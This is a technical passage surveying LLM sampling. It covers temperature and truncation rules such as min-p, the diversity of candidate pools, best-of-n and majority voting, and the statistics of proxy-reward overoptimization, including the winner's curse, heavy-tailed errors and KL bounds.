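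At high temperature, the fragile models failed mostly by producing incoherent text rather than by reasoning badly. Their share of wrong but complete answers stayed flat or fell, while the share of responses that hit the length limit or gave no readable answer rose by 26 to 78 points. One Llama response starts by explaining the gross profit method of valuing inventory and ends in a string of unrelated words. This fits the idea that small risks accumulate over a long response. MMLU-Pro answers were about twice as long as the math answers, and in a further test up to T = 2, each of three models collapsed earlier on MMLU-Pro than on math.

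La Rosa could not identify why some models are fragile, but training after the base model matters. Hermes-3-8B, which another developer trained from the same base as Llama-3.1-8B, lost only half as much accuracy. With 50 questions per task, the study was too small to rule out small benefits on robust models. At temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0, the largest gain across six of them was 3.3 points, with an upper confidence bound of 9. La Rosa also switched off extended reasoning and did not test choosing among several candidates, where the added variety from a higher temperature could be worth some lost accuracy.

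Ding and colleagues tested much higher temperatures. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K for Llama-3-8B, an earlier model of the same family.

| Rule | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 3 | T = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 75.4% | 54.1% | 9.9% | 0% |
| Top-p | 76.3% | 46.6% | 2.5% | 0% |
| Min-p | 75.4% | 62.7% | 28.8% | 0% |
| Top-nσ | 75.4% | 73.7% | 72.6% | 73.8% |
| Min-k | 77.4% | 76.7% | 76.0% | 74.8% |

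At T = 1 the rules scored within two points of one another, but at T = 10 only the two logit rules still worked. The model again mattered as much as the rule, since Qwen3-4B stayed above 91% with every rule at T = 3.

Min-k's stable accuracy across temperatures does not show that it produces varied candidates at high temperatures. A rule that kept only one token at every step would be greedy decoding, with the same accuracy at any temperature, and min-k keeps only one token at some steps, as in the customer-service example. When four people compared 200 pairs of texts from min-k and top-nσ, they preferred min-k 75 times and top-nσ 67 times, with 58 ties. The difference was not statistically significant.

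### The dispute over min-p

Nguyen and colleagues claimed that min-p improves both quality and diversity, especially at high temperatures. Their paper was among the top-rated submissions to ICLR 2025. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) examined the paper's evidence in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* and rejected the claim.

The original human study asked people to rate stories for quality and diversity. The published analysis compared min-p with top-p, but a third of the scores in the raw data were for plain sampling, without truncation. Schaeffer and colleagues ran 12 comparisons on these data, testing min-p against each of the other two samplers on both measures at three temperatures. Min-p was significantly better in five comparisons before they corrected for the number of tests. After correction, it was significantly better only in quality against plain sampling at T = 3.

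They also checked whether min-p had benefited from more tuning. They ran GSM8K on base and instruction-tuned versions of nine models, with 31 temperatures and up to six settings per rule, then compared the rules' best scores after giving each the same number of tries. In a blog post with the same title, Schaeffer (2025) reports that the rule made little difference for 15 of the 18 models and that top-p did best on the other three. With a corrected prompt format, min-p came out ahead on two models, both from the Gemma 2 family.

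Nguyen and colleagues withdrew a claim that 54,000 code repositories used min-p, which they had based on a search with many false matches. They defended the main result with a new human study. They said that the software in the first study had applied temperature after truncation, which hid the differences between the rules. (Elsewhere in the paper, they describe the same software as applying temperature first.) Participants had also missed obvious incoherence, giving 7 or 8 out of 10 to one such passage generated at T = 3.

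The new study applied temperature first and used complete stories. These are its average ratings out of 10 for the looser settings, top-p at 0.95 and min-p at 0.05.

| | Quality, T = 1 | Diversity, T = 1 | Quality, T = 2 | Diversity, T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No truncation | 7.20 | 6.50 | 1.30 | 1.33 |
| Top-p | 7.20 | 6.53 | 1.37 | 1.37 |
| Min-p | 7.33 | 6.63 | 6.03 | 7.80 |

Min-p clearly still works at T = 2, a temperature that ruins the output of the other two samplers. It is unclear whether sampling at T = 2 is useful, since quality is lower than at T = 1 with any of the samplers. The case for it rests largely on min-p's diversity rating of 7.80, the highest in the study. Schaeffer and colleagues calculated 5.80 from the published data, and with that figure min-p would be worse at T = 2 than at T = 1 on both quality and diversity.

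The critics accept that min-p can help at high temperatures, and La Rosa's results are consistent with both sides. Truncation recovers accuracy lost at high temperatures, but there is little to recover at the settings most systems use. These results don't show how min-p affects a pool of candidates, because Schaeffer's sweep measured the accuracy of single answers.

### Unlikely tokens and unlikely responses

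All these rules act on one step at a time, and the main theoretical guarantee for them also applies to each step separately. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) proved in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that discarding tokens below a probability threshold can ensure that every sampled token has a nonzero probability under the true distribution, meaning the distribution of text that the model is trained to approximate. This rules out impossible tokens, but a nonzero probability can still be extremely small, and the probability of a 600-token sequence is smaller still because it is the product of 600 token probabilities.

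A response can therefore be very unlikely even if every token in it passes the rule. With epsilon at 0.02, a response of 50 tokens could have a base probability as low as 0.02⁵⁰, or about 10⁻⁸⁵. Sampled responses rarely come near that limit, but a high temperature brings them closer because the sampler chooses less likely permitted tokens more often.

Freitag and colleagues' translation data show this. They report the average log-probability that the model assigned to the translations their selector chose, with lower values meaning less likely translations.

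| Source of the translation | Average log-probability |
|---|---|
| Epsilon 0.02, T = 1 | −10.8 |
| Ancestral sampling, T = 1 | −15.0 |
| Epsilon 0.02, T = 2 | −20.5 |
| Human translator | −30.6 |

At T = 1, epsilon sampling led to more likely translations than ancestral sampling. At T = 2 it led to less likely ones, by a factor of about 250 if the logarithms are natural, even though it excluded every token with a probability below 2%. These averages also depend on the selector, so they don't describe the pools directly. The human translations were the least likely, so a low probability doesn't make a response bad.

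Truncation also removes a much larger share of the probability of whole responses than of single tokens. Suppose a rule cuts 1% of the probability at each step. Over 600 tokens, responses with at least one forbidden token make up 99.8% of the base distribution, and the rule excludes them all. Rescaling then makes each surviving response about 400 times as likely as it was in the base distribution. In practice, the rule cuts more at steps where the model is uncertain, so responses that pass through those steps get a larger boost.

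Some of the responses lost to truncation may be good. Suppose the only correct response needs one token with a probability of 1%, and the model assigns a probability of 100% to each of its other tokens. With ancestral sampling, a pool of 100 responses has a 63% chance of containing the correct one, and a pool of 1,000 almost always does. An epsilon of 0.02 removes the 1% token, so even a pool of a million can't contain the correct response. Ding and colleagues concede that any truncation rule, including theirs, may remove the right answer when it is a rare name or fact to which the model assigns no more probability than noise.

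Plausible mistakes, such as the wrong price in the cleats problem, usually stay in, and rescaling makes them more likely.

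## What a more diverse candidate pool gains

Low temperature and truncation both make the candidates in a pool more alike. The resulting loss depends on which kind of variety disappears and how the selector chooses.

### Four meanings of diversity

Papers on sampling use "diversity" for at least four quantities:

- the entropy of the sampler, taken over whole responses
- the number of distinct responses in the pool
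- the variety of approaches or final answers among them
- the spread of true reward, from the worst candidate to the best

A pool can be high on one kind of diversity and low on another. Suppose three samplers each generate 100 responses. The first has a million equally likely ways to word one wrong solution. The second has a million equally likely wrong answers. The third answers a yes-or-no question, with each answer equally likely.

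| Sampler | Entropy | Distinct texts | Final answers | Spread of true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong solution, many wordings | 20 bits | about 100 | 1 | none |
| Many wrong answers | 20 bits | about 100 | about 100 | none |
| "Yes" or "no" | 1 bit | 2 | 2 | as wide as possible |

Only the third pool gives a selector anything to work with, although its sampler has by far the lowest entropy.

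Real models show the same mismatch. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared versions of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, before and after its developers trained it to reason and follow instructions. On story prompts, the trained model's responses were more similar in meaning but more varied in wording. The average distance in meaning between two responses fell from 0.54 to 0.20, while a measure of varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80.

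### Success with a perfect selector

Suppose every response is either right or wrong, and the selector always recognises a right one. If a single draw is right with probability p, the chance that n independent draws include a right one has the same form as the chance of a tail token in a long response:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each draw has a small probability p of success, it takes about 3/p draws to have a 95% chance of at least one success. That is about 300 draws when p is 1% and 3,000 when p is 0.1%.

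For a single prompt, a higher p is better at every pool size, so the temperature that works best for one draw also works best for a thousand, as *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) points out. This does not hold for a set of prompts. Suppose a cool sampler answers an easy prompt correctly 95% of the time and a hard one 0.1% of the time, while a warm sampler answers the easy prompt correctly 60% of the time and the hard one 5%. The table gives the average success rate over the two prompts.

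| Pool size | Cool sampler | Warm sampler |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.6% | 32.5% |
| 3 | 50.1% | 53.9% |
| 10 | 50.5% | 70.1% |
| 100 | 54.8% | 99.7% |

The warm sampler is much worse with a single answer but better with three candidates. As the number of candidates grows, both samplers soon solve the easy prompt almost every time, so the cool sampler's advantage there nearly disappears, while the warm sampler keeps improving on the hard prompt.

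The same thing happens when quality is a matter of degree. If true reward is normally distributed, the best of n candidates is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean for n = 4 and 2.51 for n = 100. At n = 4, a sampler with a mean of 4.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5 therefore does about as well as one with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1. At n = 100, the first sampler's best candidate has an average reward of 8.3, compared with 7.5 for the second.

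*Diverse Preference Learning* found that the best temperature for a set of problems tended to rise with n, and that harder problems had higher best temperatures. But difficulty does not reliably predict the best temperature. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) compared subsets of benchmarks with the full benchmarks. In the 1,526 cases where both the typical difficulty and the best temperature changed, the temperature moved in the predicted direction only 807 times, or 53%.

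A system can also sample at several temperatures instead of choosing one. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) reports that easy questions can be solved at any temperature and that higher temperatures also produce the solutions found at lower ones. Its method saves computation by stopping early on a question when the answers within each temperature largely agree and every temperature favours the same answer.

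### Variety from the prompt

Variety can come from changing the prompt as well as from temperature. Suppose a question can be phrased two ways. Each response fails 90% of the time with one phrasing and 50% of the time with the other, but nobody knows which is which. If a system picks one phrasing at random and draws ten responses, all ten fail 17.5% of the time. If it draws five responses with each phrasing, all ten fail only 1.8% of the time.

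Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this result in *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference*. The advantage grows with the pool size and with how much the failure rate varies between prompts. It shrinks if the changes to the prompt make individual answers worse.

In the experiments, GPT-4o-mini wrote 100 answers to each problem at a temperature of 0.6, and a problem counted as solved if at least one answer was right. The experiments compared using the same prompt every time to adding a different suggestion for solving the problem each time. In the most varied version, four models supplied the suggestions.

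| Task | Same prompt | Varied suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions (MMLU-Pro) | 78.5% | 87.0% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 73.0% | 79.0% |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | 90.9% | 95.1% |

The suggestions had to be relevant to help. Baking tips did not raise success, nor did repeating the question word for word. On MBPP, another set of programming problems, adding general problem-solving instructions raised success from 82.1% to 89.9%, while adding lines of a nonsense poem gave 81.6%. Higher temperatures generally helped too, and varied prompts gave a further gain.

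These numbers measure how often the pool contained a right answer, which is an easy test to pass on multiple-choice questions. With ten options, 100 random guesses would almost always include the right one. GPT-4o-mini scored only 78.5% with a fixed prompt, which suggests that it kept repeating the same wrong answers.

The researchers also had the model rate its own mathematics solutions, and varied prompts still helped. But they counted a problem as solved if any of the ten top-rated solutions was right, which is easier than picking a single correct solution.

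### Why voting needs concentration

Best-of-n with a perfect selector needs only one correct candidate, while majority voting needs the correct answer to be more common than any other. Wang and colleagues state that, as the pool grows without limit, best-of-n always succeeds if the correct answer has nonzero probability, but voting always succeeds only if the correct answer is the most likely one.

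In the two-prompt example, voting removes the warm sampler's advantage. With a large pool, the correct answer wins the vote on the easy prompt under both samplers. On the hard prompt, the warm sampler gives the correct answer 5% of the time, so any more common wrong answer beats it. If the higher temperature had also cut success on the easy prompt to 30%, with one wrong answer at 35%, the vote would pick the wrong answer there too.

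Wang and colleagues found that varied prompts brought no consistent improvement on the MATH problems when the answer was chosen by voting, although they had helped when one correct candidate was enough.

Voting needs some randomness, because greedy decoding produces identical candidates. *Decision Aggregation under Quantal Response* (2026) compared temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1 on 500 multiple-choice mathematics questions. With three or five votes, results improved as the temperature rose.

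Temperature can also change which answer wins the vote, even though it leaves the ranking of tokens unchanged. Many solutions can lead to the same final answer, and temperature can raise or lower their combined probability. A model's most likely solution may be wrong even though most of its other solutions reach the right answer. Moderate randomness adds those other solutions to the vote, while too much spreads the votes across too many answers or produces too many errors.

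### How far selectors fall short of coverage

Researchers measure coverage as the share of problems for which at least one of n candidates is correct, also written pass@n or pass@k. To estimate it, they usually draw a larger pool of N, count the C correct responses, and compute the chance that a random subset of k contains at least one:

1 − [number of ways to choose k from the N − C wrong responses] / [number of ways to choose k from all N]

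In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew up to 10,000 responses per problem and showed how far coverage and actual performance can diverge. They tried three ways of selecting an answer to mathematics problems: majority vote, best-of-n with a reward model, and a vote weighted by the reward model's scores. These are the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 128 MATH problems.

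| Responses per problem | Coverage | Best of the three selectors |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 82.9% | 40.5% |
| 10,000 | 98.4% | 41.4% |

At 10,000 responses, the pools contained a correct answer for 126 of the 128 problems, but the best selector chose correctly for only 53. All three selectors levelled off at around 100 responses. The theory predicts this for voting, because a correct answer that appears in 1% of responses never becomes the most common one, however large the pool.

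Automatic checks worked much better. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software problems with tests, the share solved rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250 attempts.

Coverage at such large pool sizes probably overstates ability, because a response counts as correct if its final answer matches, even if its reasoning is wrong. Brown and colleagues checked the reasoning in 105 correct answers to grade-school problems and found it valid in over 90%. They did not check it for the harder MATH problems, where the coverage of Pythia-160M, a very small model, rose from 0.27% with one response to 57% with 10,000. Lucky guesses may explain much of that rise, since many answers are small whole numbers.

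*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) defines the gap as coverage minus the success rate after selection, and combines the scores of several imperfect verifiers to reduce it. *Variation in Verification* (2025) kept GPT-4o as the verifier and varied the model generating the answers. The verifier helped most with generators of weak to medium strength, but for some pairs of models, adding it left the weaker one further behind the stronger one.

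In *Best-of-Majority*, Di, Ji and colleagues (2025) drew between 100 and 2,000 answers per problem from Qwen3-4B on AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition. Best-of-n with a reward model tended to become less accurate as the pool grew, and the accuracy of voting stayed low at every pool size.

Their own method discards answers that appear too rarely, then picks the one with the highest reward among the rest. It held up better than voting and best-of-n as the pool grew, and beat both with 200 or more answers. On the easier MATH-500 problems, with pools of 500, it scored between 86.0% and 87.4% depending on the cut-off, compared with 86.4% for voting and 83.6% for best-of-n. Its advantage there was mostly over best-of-n, so the benefit came mainly from ignoring rare answers that the reward model overrated.

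Another approach has the model combine several candidates into a new answer instead of picking one. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) tested this over several rounds with two 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models. Accuracy never exceeded the coverage of the first four candidates. Raising the temperature of the first round from 0.6 to 1.0 increased coverage and improved the combined answers, while the accuracy of single answers barely changed.

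### Predicting a good temperature

Developers usually find the best temperature by testing several on problems with known answers. Du, Yang and Welleck (2025), in *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference*, propose a method that needs no answers:

1. Generate responses to a sample of the task's questions at temperatures of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on.
2. At each temperature, compute the average entropy of the token probabilities.
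3. Plot the logarithm of that entropy against temperature, and find the point where the curve changes from bending downward to bending upward.
4. Use that temperature for majority voting, or add 0.1 for best-of-n.

As temperature increases, entropy rises slowly at first and then jumps. The jump comes from the sampled text, where one bad token makes the following tokens more uncertain and the errors multiply. When the researchers made the model follow its own greedy text at the same temperatures, entropy stayed low, so flatter token probabilities alone don't explain the jump. The method sets the temperature near the point where the jump begins. It adds 0.1 for best-of-n, which tolerates bad candidates better than voting does. On MATH, the best temperatures averaged 0.78 for best-of-n and 0.68 for voting.

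The researchers tested 13 models on 200 MATH problems with voting, and 13 on 100 MBPP programming problems with best-of-n, using pools of 128 candidates. They called a temperature near-optimal if its accuracy was within two percentage points of the best. The predicted temperature met that standard for 12 models on MATH and 11 on MBPP. The table shows the average accuracy loss, in percentage points, compared with each model's best temperature.

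| Temperature | MATH, voting | MBPP, best-of-n |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.6 | 22.5 |
| 0.3 | 3.5 | 10.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 5.1 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| 1.1 | 7.2 | 4.2 |
| Predicted for each model | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The method beats the best fixed temperature by only about half a point, but a badly chosen fixed temperature lowers the score by far more. Forty sampled responses were enough to make a good prediction for one Llama model.

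The best temperature depended on how the model had been trained. Llemma-7B did best on MATH between 0.3 and 0.7, while a version fine-tuned on mathematics problems did best between 0.7 and 1.5. Models trained for the task generally worked well at higher temperatures. Du and colleagues suggest 0.9 to 1.1 for such models and 0.5 to 0.7 for general-purpose ones.

The recommended temperatures may be too high for other setups. The MATH runs also used top-k with k = 20, so the best temperatures may be lower without truncation. On MBPP, the researchers selected candidates with the benchmark's own tests, which they treated as a perfect reward model, so the extra 0.1 may be too much for a reward model that makes mistakes.

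### Less variety after post-training

Developers turn a base model into an assistant through post-training, which includes fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning. *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (2022) gave early evidence that post-training changes the best temperature. After a model trained on its own answers, the best temperature for voting rose from 0.7 to 1.2. The researchers attributed this to training reducing the entropy of the model's output.

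*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, describes a similar shift after training on human preferences. Meta's researchers scored up to 100 responses per prompt with a reward model. The highest score rose with the number of responses, while the median stayed flat. With 10 to 100 responses, the preference-trained model reached its highest scores at temperatures of 1.2 to 1.3. These scores are proxy rewards, however, so a temperature chosen this way may also produce more responses that the reward model overrates.

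To find where Olmo 3 lost its variety, Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 responses per prompt on 15 tasks and measured the average distance in meaning between responses. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's value.

| Version | Fine-tuning on examples | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
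| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

The Think version learned to reason from examples written by only two other models, which may explain its steep early loss of variety. RL-Zero kept most of its variety but was far less accurate, scoring at most 61% on grade-school mathematics, compared with 93% for Think.

Some of the lost variety was worthless because it came from wrong answers that the trained models no longer gave. On HumanEval, less than 10% of the loss remained when the researchers compared only correct programs. On mathematics problems, 57 to 64% of the loss remained among correct solutions, so those had also become more alike.

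The loss still affects what a larger pool can achieve. On HumanEval, Think solved 87.7% of problems with one attempt and Instruct solved 81.2%. With 16 attempts, Instruct solved more, at 98.2% to Think's 95.7%. This real pair of models shows the same crossover as the cool and warm samplers.

Voting also helped less. On grade-school math, a vote over 16 answers improved the base model by 24 points and Think by only 0.4, though Think had little room to improve. A fairer comparison is between two versions that both scored about 49% on algebra problems. The one with more varied correct answers gained 15 points from voting, and the other gained 7. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, voting made every version worse because the models' most common answer was often the misconception.

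Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes at the sampling stage cannot fix the loss of variety on their own. But their main comparison used a single temperature of 0.6, so it does not show how much variety a higher temperature would restore. Switching off the Think models' written reasoning lowered accuracy without restoring variety.

*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) found that larger post-trained models produced outputs that varied less in meaning than those of smaller ones, a pattern the base models did not show. Asking for several answers in one prompt, so that the model can see its earlier ones, increased variety but did not restore it to the base models' level.

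## Why choosing the highest score favours the proxy's mistakes

A larger and more varied pool also contains more responses that the proxy overrates. The highest-scoring response may be good, or it may be one of these.

### The winner's curse in numbers

The proxy reward of any response is its true reward plus an error:

proxy reward = true reward + error

Suppose the true reward and the error are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Although the error averages zero across all responses, it is positive on average among winners, because selection favours responses whose error raised their score. The table gives the winner's average values.

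| Pool size | Proxy reward | True reward | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |

On average, half of the winner's score is error at every pool size above 1, because the true reward and the error both have a standard deviation of 1. If the error's standard deviation were 2, error would make up four-fifths of the score on average, and the winner of a pool of 100 would have an average true reward of only 1.12.

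Under this winner's curse, the proxy increasingly overstates the winner's quality as n grows, but the true reward still rises, so this is not yet reward hacking. The true reward falls only if the responses with the very highest scores are worse than those with slightly lower scores.

### A small share of responses that fool the proxy

Suppose the proxy overrates a fraction q of the sampler's responses so much that they outscore all others. One of them is selected whenever a pool of n responses contains at least one, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − q)^n. This is the same formula as for tail tokens in a long response.

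Suppose also that 10% of draws are correct and that the proxy perfectly ranks all the responses that don't fool it. Best-of-n then returns a correct response if the pool contains at least one correct response and none that fool the proxy, which has probability (1 − q)^n − (0.9 − q)^n.

| Pool size | Fooled, q = 0.1% | Correct, q = 0.1% | Fooled, q = 1% | Correct, q = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 10% | 1% | 10% |
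| 10 | 1% | 65% | 10% | 59% |
| 100 | 10% | 90% | 63% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 37% | almost 100% | almost 0% |

As the pool of candidates grows, accuracy first rises because the pool is more likely to contain a correct response, then falls because it is also more likely to contain an incorrect one that the proxy scores higher. When q is 0.1%, accuracy peaks at 95% with 44 candidates. When q is 1%, it peaks at 73% with 23.

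Multiplying q by ten raises the risk about as much as multiplying n by ten. If a decoding setting raises q from 0.1% to 1%, a pool of 100 becomes about as risky as a pool of 1,000 was before, even though the model and the proxy are unchanged. Truncation lowers q if it removes the responses that fool the proxy, and raises q if it keeps them.

### Light and heavy tails

Whether a proxy makes errors large enough to score a bad response above every good one depends on the tail of its error distribution, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call the law weak when increasing the measure further is useless for the real goal, and strong when it is harmful. They prove that the tail of the error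 distribution determines which version applies.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyses a selector that accepts every response scoring above a threshold, as that threshold rises without limit. The paper uses the standard definition of a heavy tail, one that shrinks more slowly than any exponential function. If the error is independent of the true reward and has a much heavier tail, the average true reward of the accepted responses returns to what it would be without selection. If the error has a light enough tail and the true reward has no upper limit, the average true reward grows without limit.

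Suppose a response's score is its true reward plus an error, and true reward follows a standard normal distribution. A score of 10 could come from a true reward of 0 and an error of 10, or from a true reward of 3 and an error of 7. If the error is also standard normal, the second combination is about a billion times as likely, because an error of 10 is so much rarer than one of 7. If the error instead has a heavy tail whose density falls as 1/x³, an error of 10 is only about three times rarer than one of 7, while a true reward of 3 is 90 times rarer than one of 0. The first combination is then about 31 times as likely. An extreme score is therefore good evidence of quality when the error has a light tail, but mostly reflects an extreme error when the tail is heavy.

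Gui and colleagues derive three outcomes for best-of-n when the true reward has an upper limit and the error is independent of the true reward. The last column shows their result for responses that are wrong (0) or right (1) equally often.

| Error distribution | True reward as n grows without limit | Limit in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | approaches the best possible | 1 |
| Laplace, scale 1 | rises to a plateau | 0.73 |
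| Student-t | returns to the average | 0.50 |

The Laplace distribution lies between the other two. Each extra unit of error is e times less likely than the last, however large the error is, so beyond a certain score, a higher score gives no more information about quality.

A heavy tail may do no harm at practical pool sizes. The Student-t distribution has heavier tails when it has fewer degrees of freedom. In simulations with pools of up to 512, Gui and colleagues found clear declines in true reward with 6 degrees of freedom or fewer. With 30 degrees of freedom, the true reward was still rising at 512, although in theory it must eventually return to the average.

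Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in real reward models. They had Starling 7B-alpha score 16,000 short texts that Llama 7B-chat generated at a temperature of 1, and the scores were roughly normal. Scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens were harder to classify. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but do not prove them. The researchers also think real errors probably depend on true reward, whereas their more hopeful results assume the two are independent.

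They also searched directly for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. No feasible number of ordinary draws would produce that sequence. A search that edits tokens can therefore find proxy mistakes that best-of-n would never reach.

### When the size of the error depends on quality

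Normal errors can also cause reward hacking if they vary more for bad responses than for good ones. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring correct response and the highest-scoring incorrect one. Suppose the scores of correct responses are normal with mean μc and standard deviation σc, and those of incorrect responses are normal with mean μw and standard deviation σw. True reward then rises and later falls exactly when:

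μc > μw and σw > σc

The means matter most in small pools, where correct responses usually win because they score higher on average. The maximum of a large pool depends more on the spread, so a wider spread eventually gives incorrect responses the top score. Yano and colleagues estimate the pool size at which this happens as:

n* = exp[(μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²)]

If correct responses have a mean score of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and incorrect responses have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5, n* is about 7. If the incorrect responses' standard deviation is 1.25 instead, n* is about 3,000. These figures are rough because the formula ignores how common correct responses are and overstates how fast a maximum grows, so the real crossover comes at an n several times larger. But n* is still very sensitive to modest differences in spread.

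Gui and colleagues prove a similar result for true reward on a continuous scale. If the proxy's error is normally distributed and its variance is greatest at one level of true reward, best-of-n converges on responses at that level as the pool grows. If that level is below average, best-of-n with a large enough pool does worse than choosing at random.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) describes a worse case, in which the proxy's error is heavy-tailed and tends to be large when the true reward is small. Maximising the proxy then minimises the true reward. If the heavy-tailed error were independent of the true reward, maximising the proxy would only return the true reward to its average.

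These results explain why the usual test of a reward model, which measures how often it scores the better of two responses higher, can miss the danger. In Yano and colleagues' analysis, that accuracy determines whether two candidates are better than one, but the tails determine what happens in large pools. At n = 64, almost half of all winners come from the top 1% of the proxy's ranking. In one of Gui and colleagues' simulations, best-of-n performance declined even though the proxy ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

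The same team found a case with real answers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote 256 answers to each of 500 competition mathematics problems, and a reward model called Tulu scored them. When Tulu received both question and answer, accuracy peaked at n = 64 with no clear decline afterwards. When it received only the answer, accuracy peaked at n = 4 and fell by 6 percentage points by n = 256, and its top-ranked 1% of answers were correct less often than the average answer. The decline almost disappeared when the researchers masked the question but kept the usual question-and-answer layout, which suggests that the unfamiliar layout caused the decline rather than the missing question.

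### Distance from the sampler and from the base distribution

Gao and colleagues' 2022 experiments made the rise and fall of true reward the standard picture of overoptimization. Researchers often plot such curves against the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, which measures how far one distribution has moved from another:

KL(P‖Q) = the average of log[P(y)/Q(y)] over responses y drawn from P

KL divergence is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms, and is zero between identical distributions. It lets us compare selection methods with different settings, such as best-of-n and reinforcement learning, on one axis.

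For best-of-n, the calculation uses proxy ranks. Give each possible response a rank u between 0 and 1, so that u is the share of the sampler's draws that score lower. A single draw is equally likely to have any rank, while the winner's rank has density n × u^(n−1). The average logarithm of that density is:

log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula gives 1.4 nats for n = 10, 3.6 for n = 100 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. Many papers use it as the exact KL of best-of-n, but *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that it is only an upper bound. Its example is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Even if best-of-n always returns the better one, the KL is only log 2, or about 0.7 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when every response is so unlikely that the pool contains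 no repeats. When the sampler often repeats responses, as at low temperature, the KL can be well below the bound.

The formula measures the distance from the sampler, which temperature or truncation may already have moved away from the base distribution. The distance that top-p sampling can add follows from its definition:

1. With p = 0.95, the kept tokens have a combined probability of at least 0.95. Rescaling therefore multiplies each one's probability by at most 1/0.95.
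2. The logarithm of 1/0.95 is 0.051, so each step adds at most 0.051 nats.
3. The logarithms add up over the response, so 100 tokens add at most 5.1 nats.

Selecting the best of 100 candidates adds at most 3.6 nats, so this mild truncation, which can add up to 5.1 nats, can move the output further than the selection does. Best-of-n would need about 460 candidates to match that limit. Together, the two steps can move the output as much as 8.7 nats from the base distribution, but a report that covered only the selection step would give 3.6. For a 600-token response, the limit for top-p rises to 31 nats. The actual figure is usually lower because the kept tokens often have a combined probability above 0.95.

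Changing the temperature also shifts the sampling distribution. In the customer-service example, lowering it from 1 to 0.5 adds 0.14 nats per step, or 14 nats over 100 such steps. In real text, many tokens are nearly certain and add much less.

These distances are not comparable as measures of risk, because selection moves probability towards responses with high proxy scores, including those the proxy overrates, while top-p moves it away from unlikely tokens without using the proxy. A small KL also doesn't guarantee safety. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy reward has a heavy tail, some distributions have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL from the starting distribution. When the heavy tail comes from the proxy's error, these distributions may have no higher true reward than the starting one.

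### When the curve has a single peak

Khalaf and colleagues define reward hacking for any selection method with a strength setting, such as n, where increasing the setting raises both the expected proxy reward and the KL divergence from the sampler. Hacking occurs if the expected true reward is always lower beyond some setting, and they call the largest such setting the hacking threshold.

Their main theorem says that as selection gets stronger, the expected true reward either moves in one direction throughout or has exactly one turning point. It assumes that:

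- the proxy gives every response a different score, which researchers can convert to evenly spread ranks between 0 and 1
- stronger selection steadily shifts probability towards higher ranks, as best-of-n does
- true reward has a lower and an upper limit

The theorem allows four patterns. Which one occurs depends on how true reward changes with proxy rank at the two ends of the ranking.

| Pattern | True reward near the lowest ranks | True reward near the highest ranks | Effect of raising n |
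|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | rises | rises | helps throughout |
| Reward hacking | rises | falls | helps, then harms |
| "Reward grokking" | falls | rises | harms, then helps |
| Immediate decline | falls | falls | harms throughout |

In the toy case with five responses, proxy A causes reward hacking and proxy B causes immediate decline.

The theorem is too broad as stated, because limits on true reward do not guarantee a single turning point. Suppose responses are correct if their proxy rank is below 0.5 or between 0.99 and 0.999, and wrong otherwise. Best-of-n is then correct 51% of the time at n = 1, 9% at n = 10, 68% at n = 200 and 0.7% at n = 5,000. The true reward falls, rises and falls again as n increases. The proof fails because it applies a result about fixed functions to a function that changes with n.

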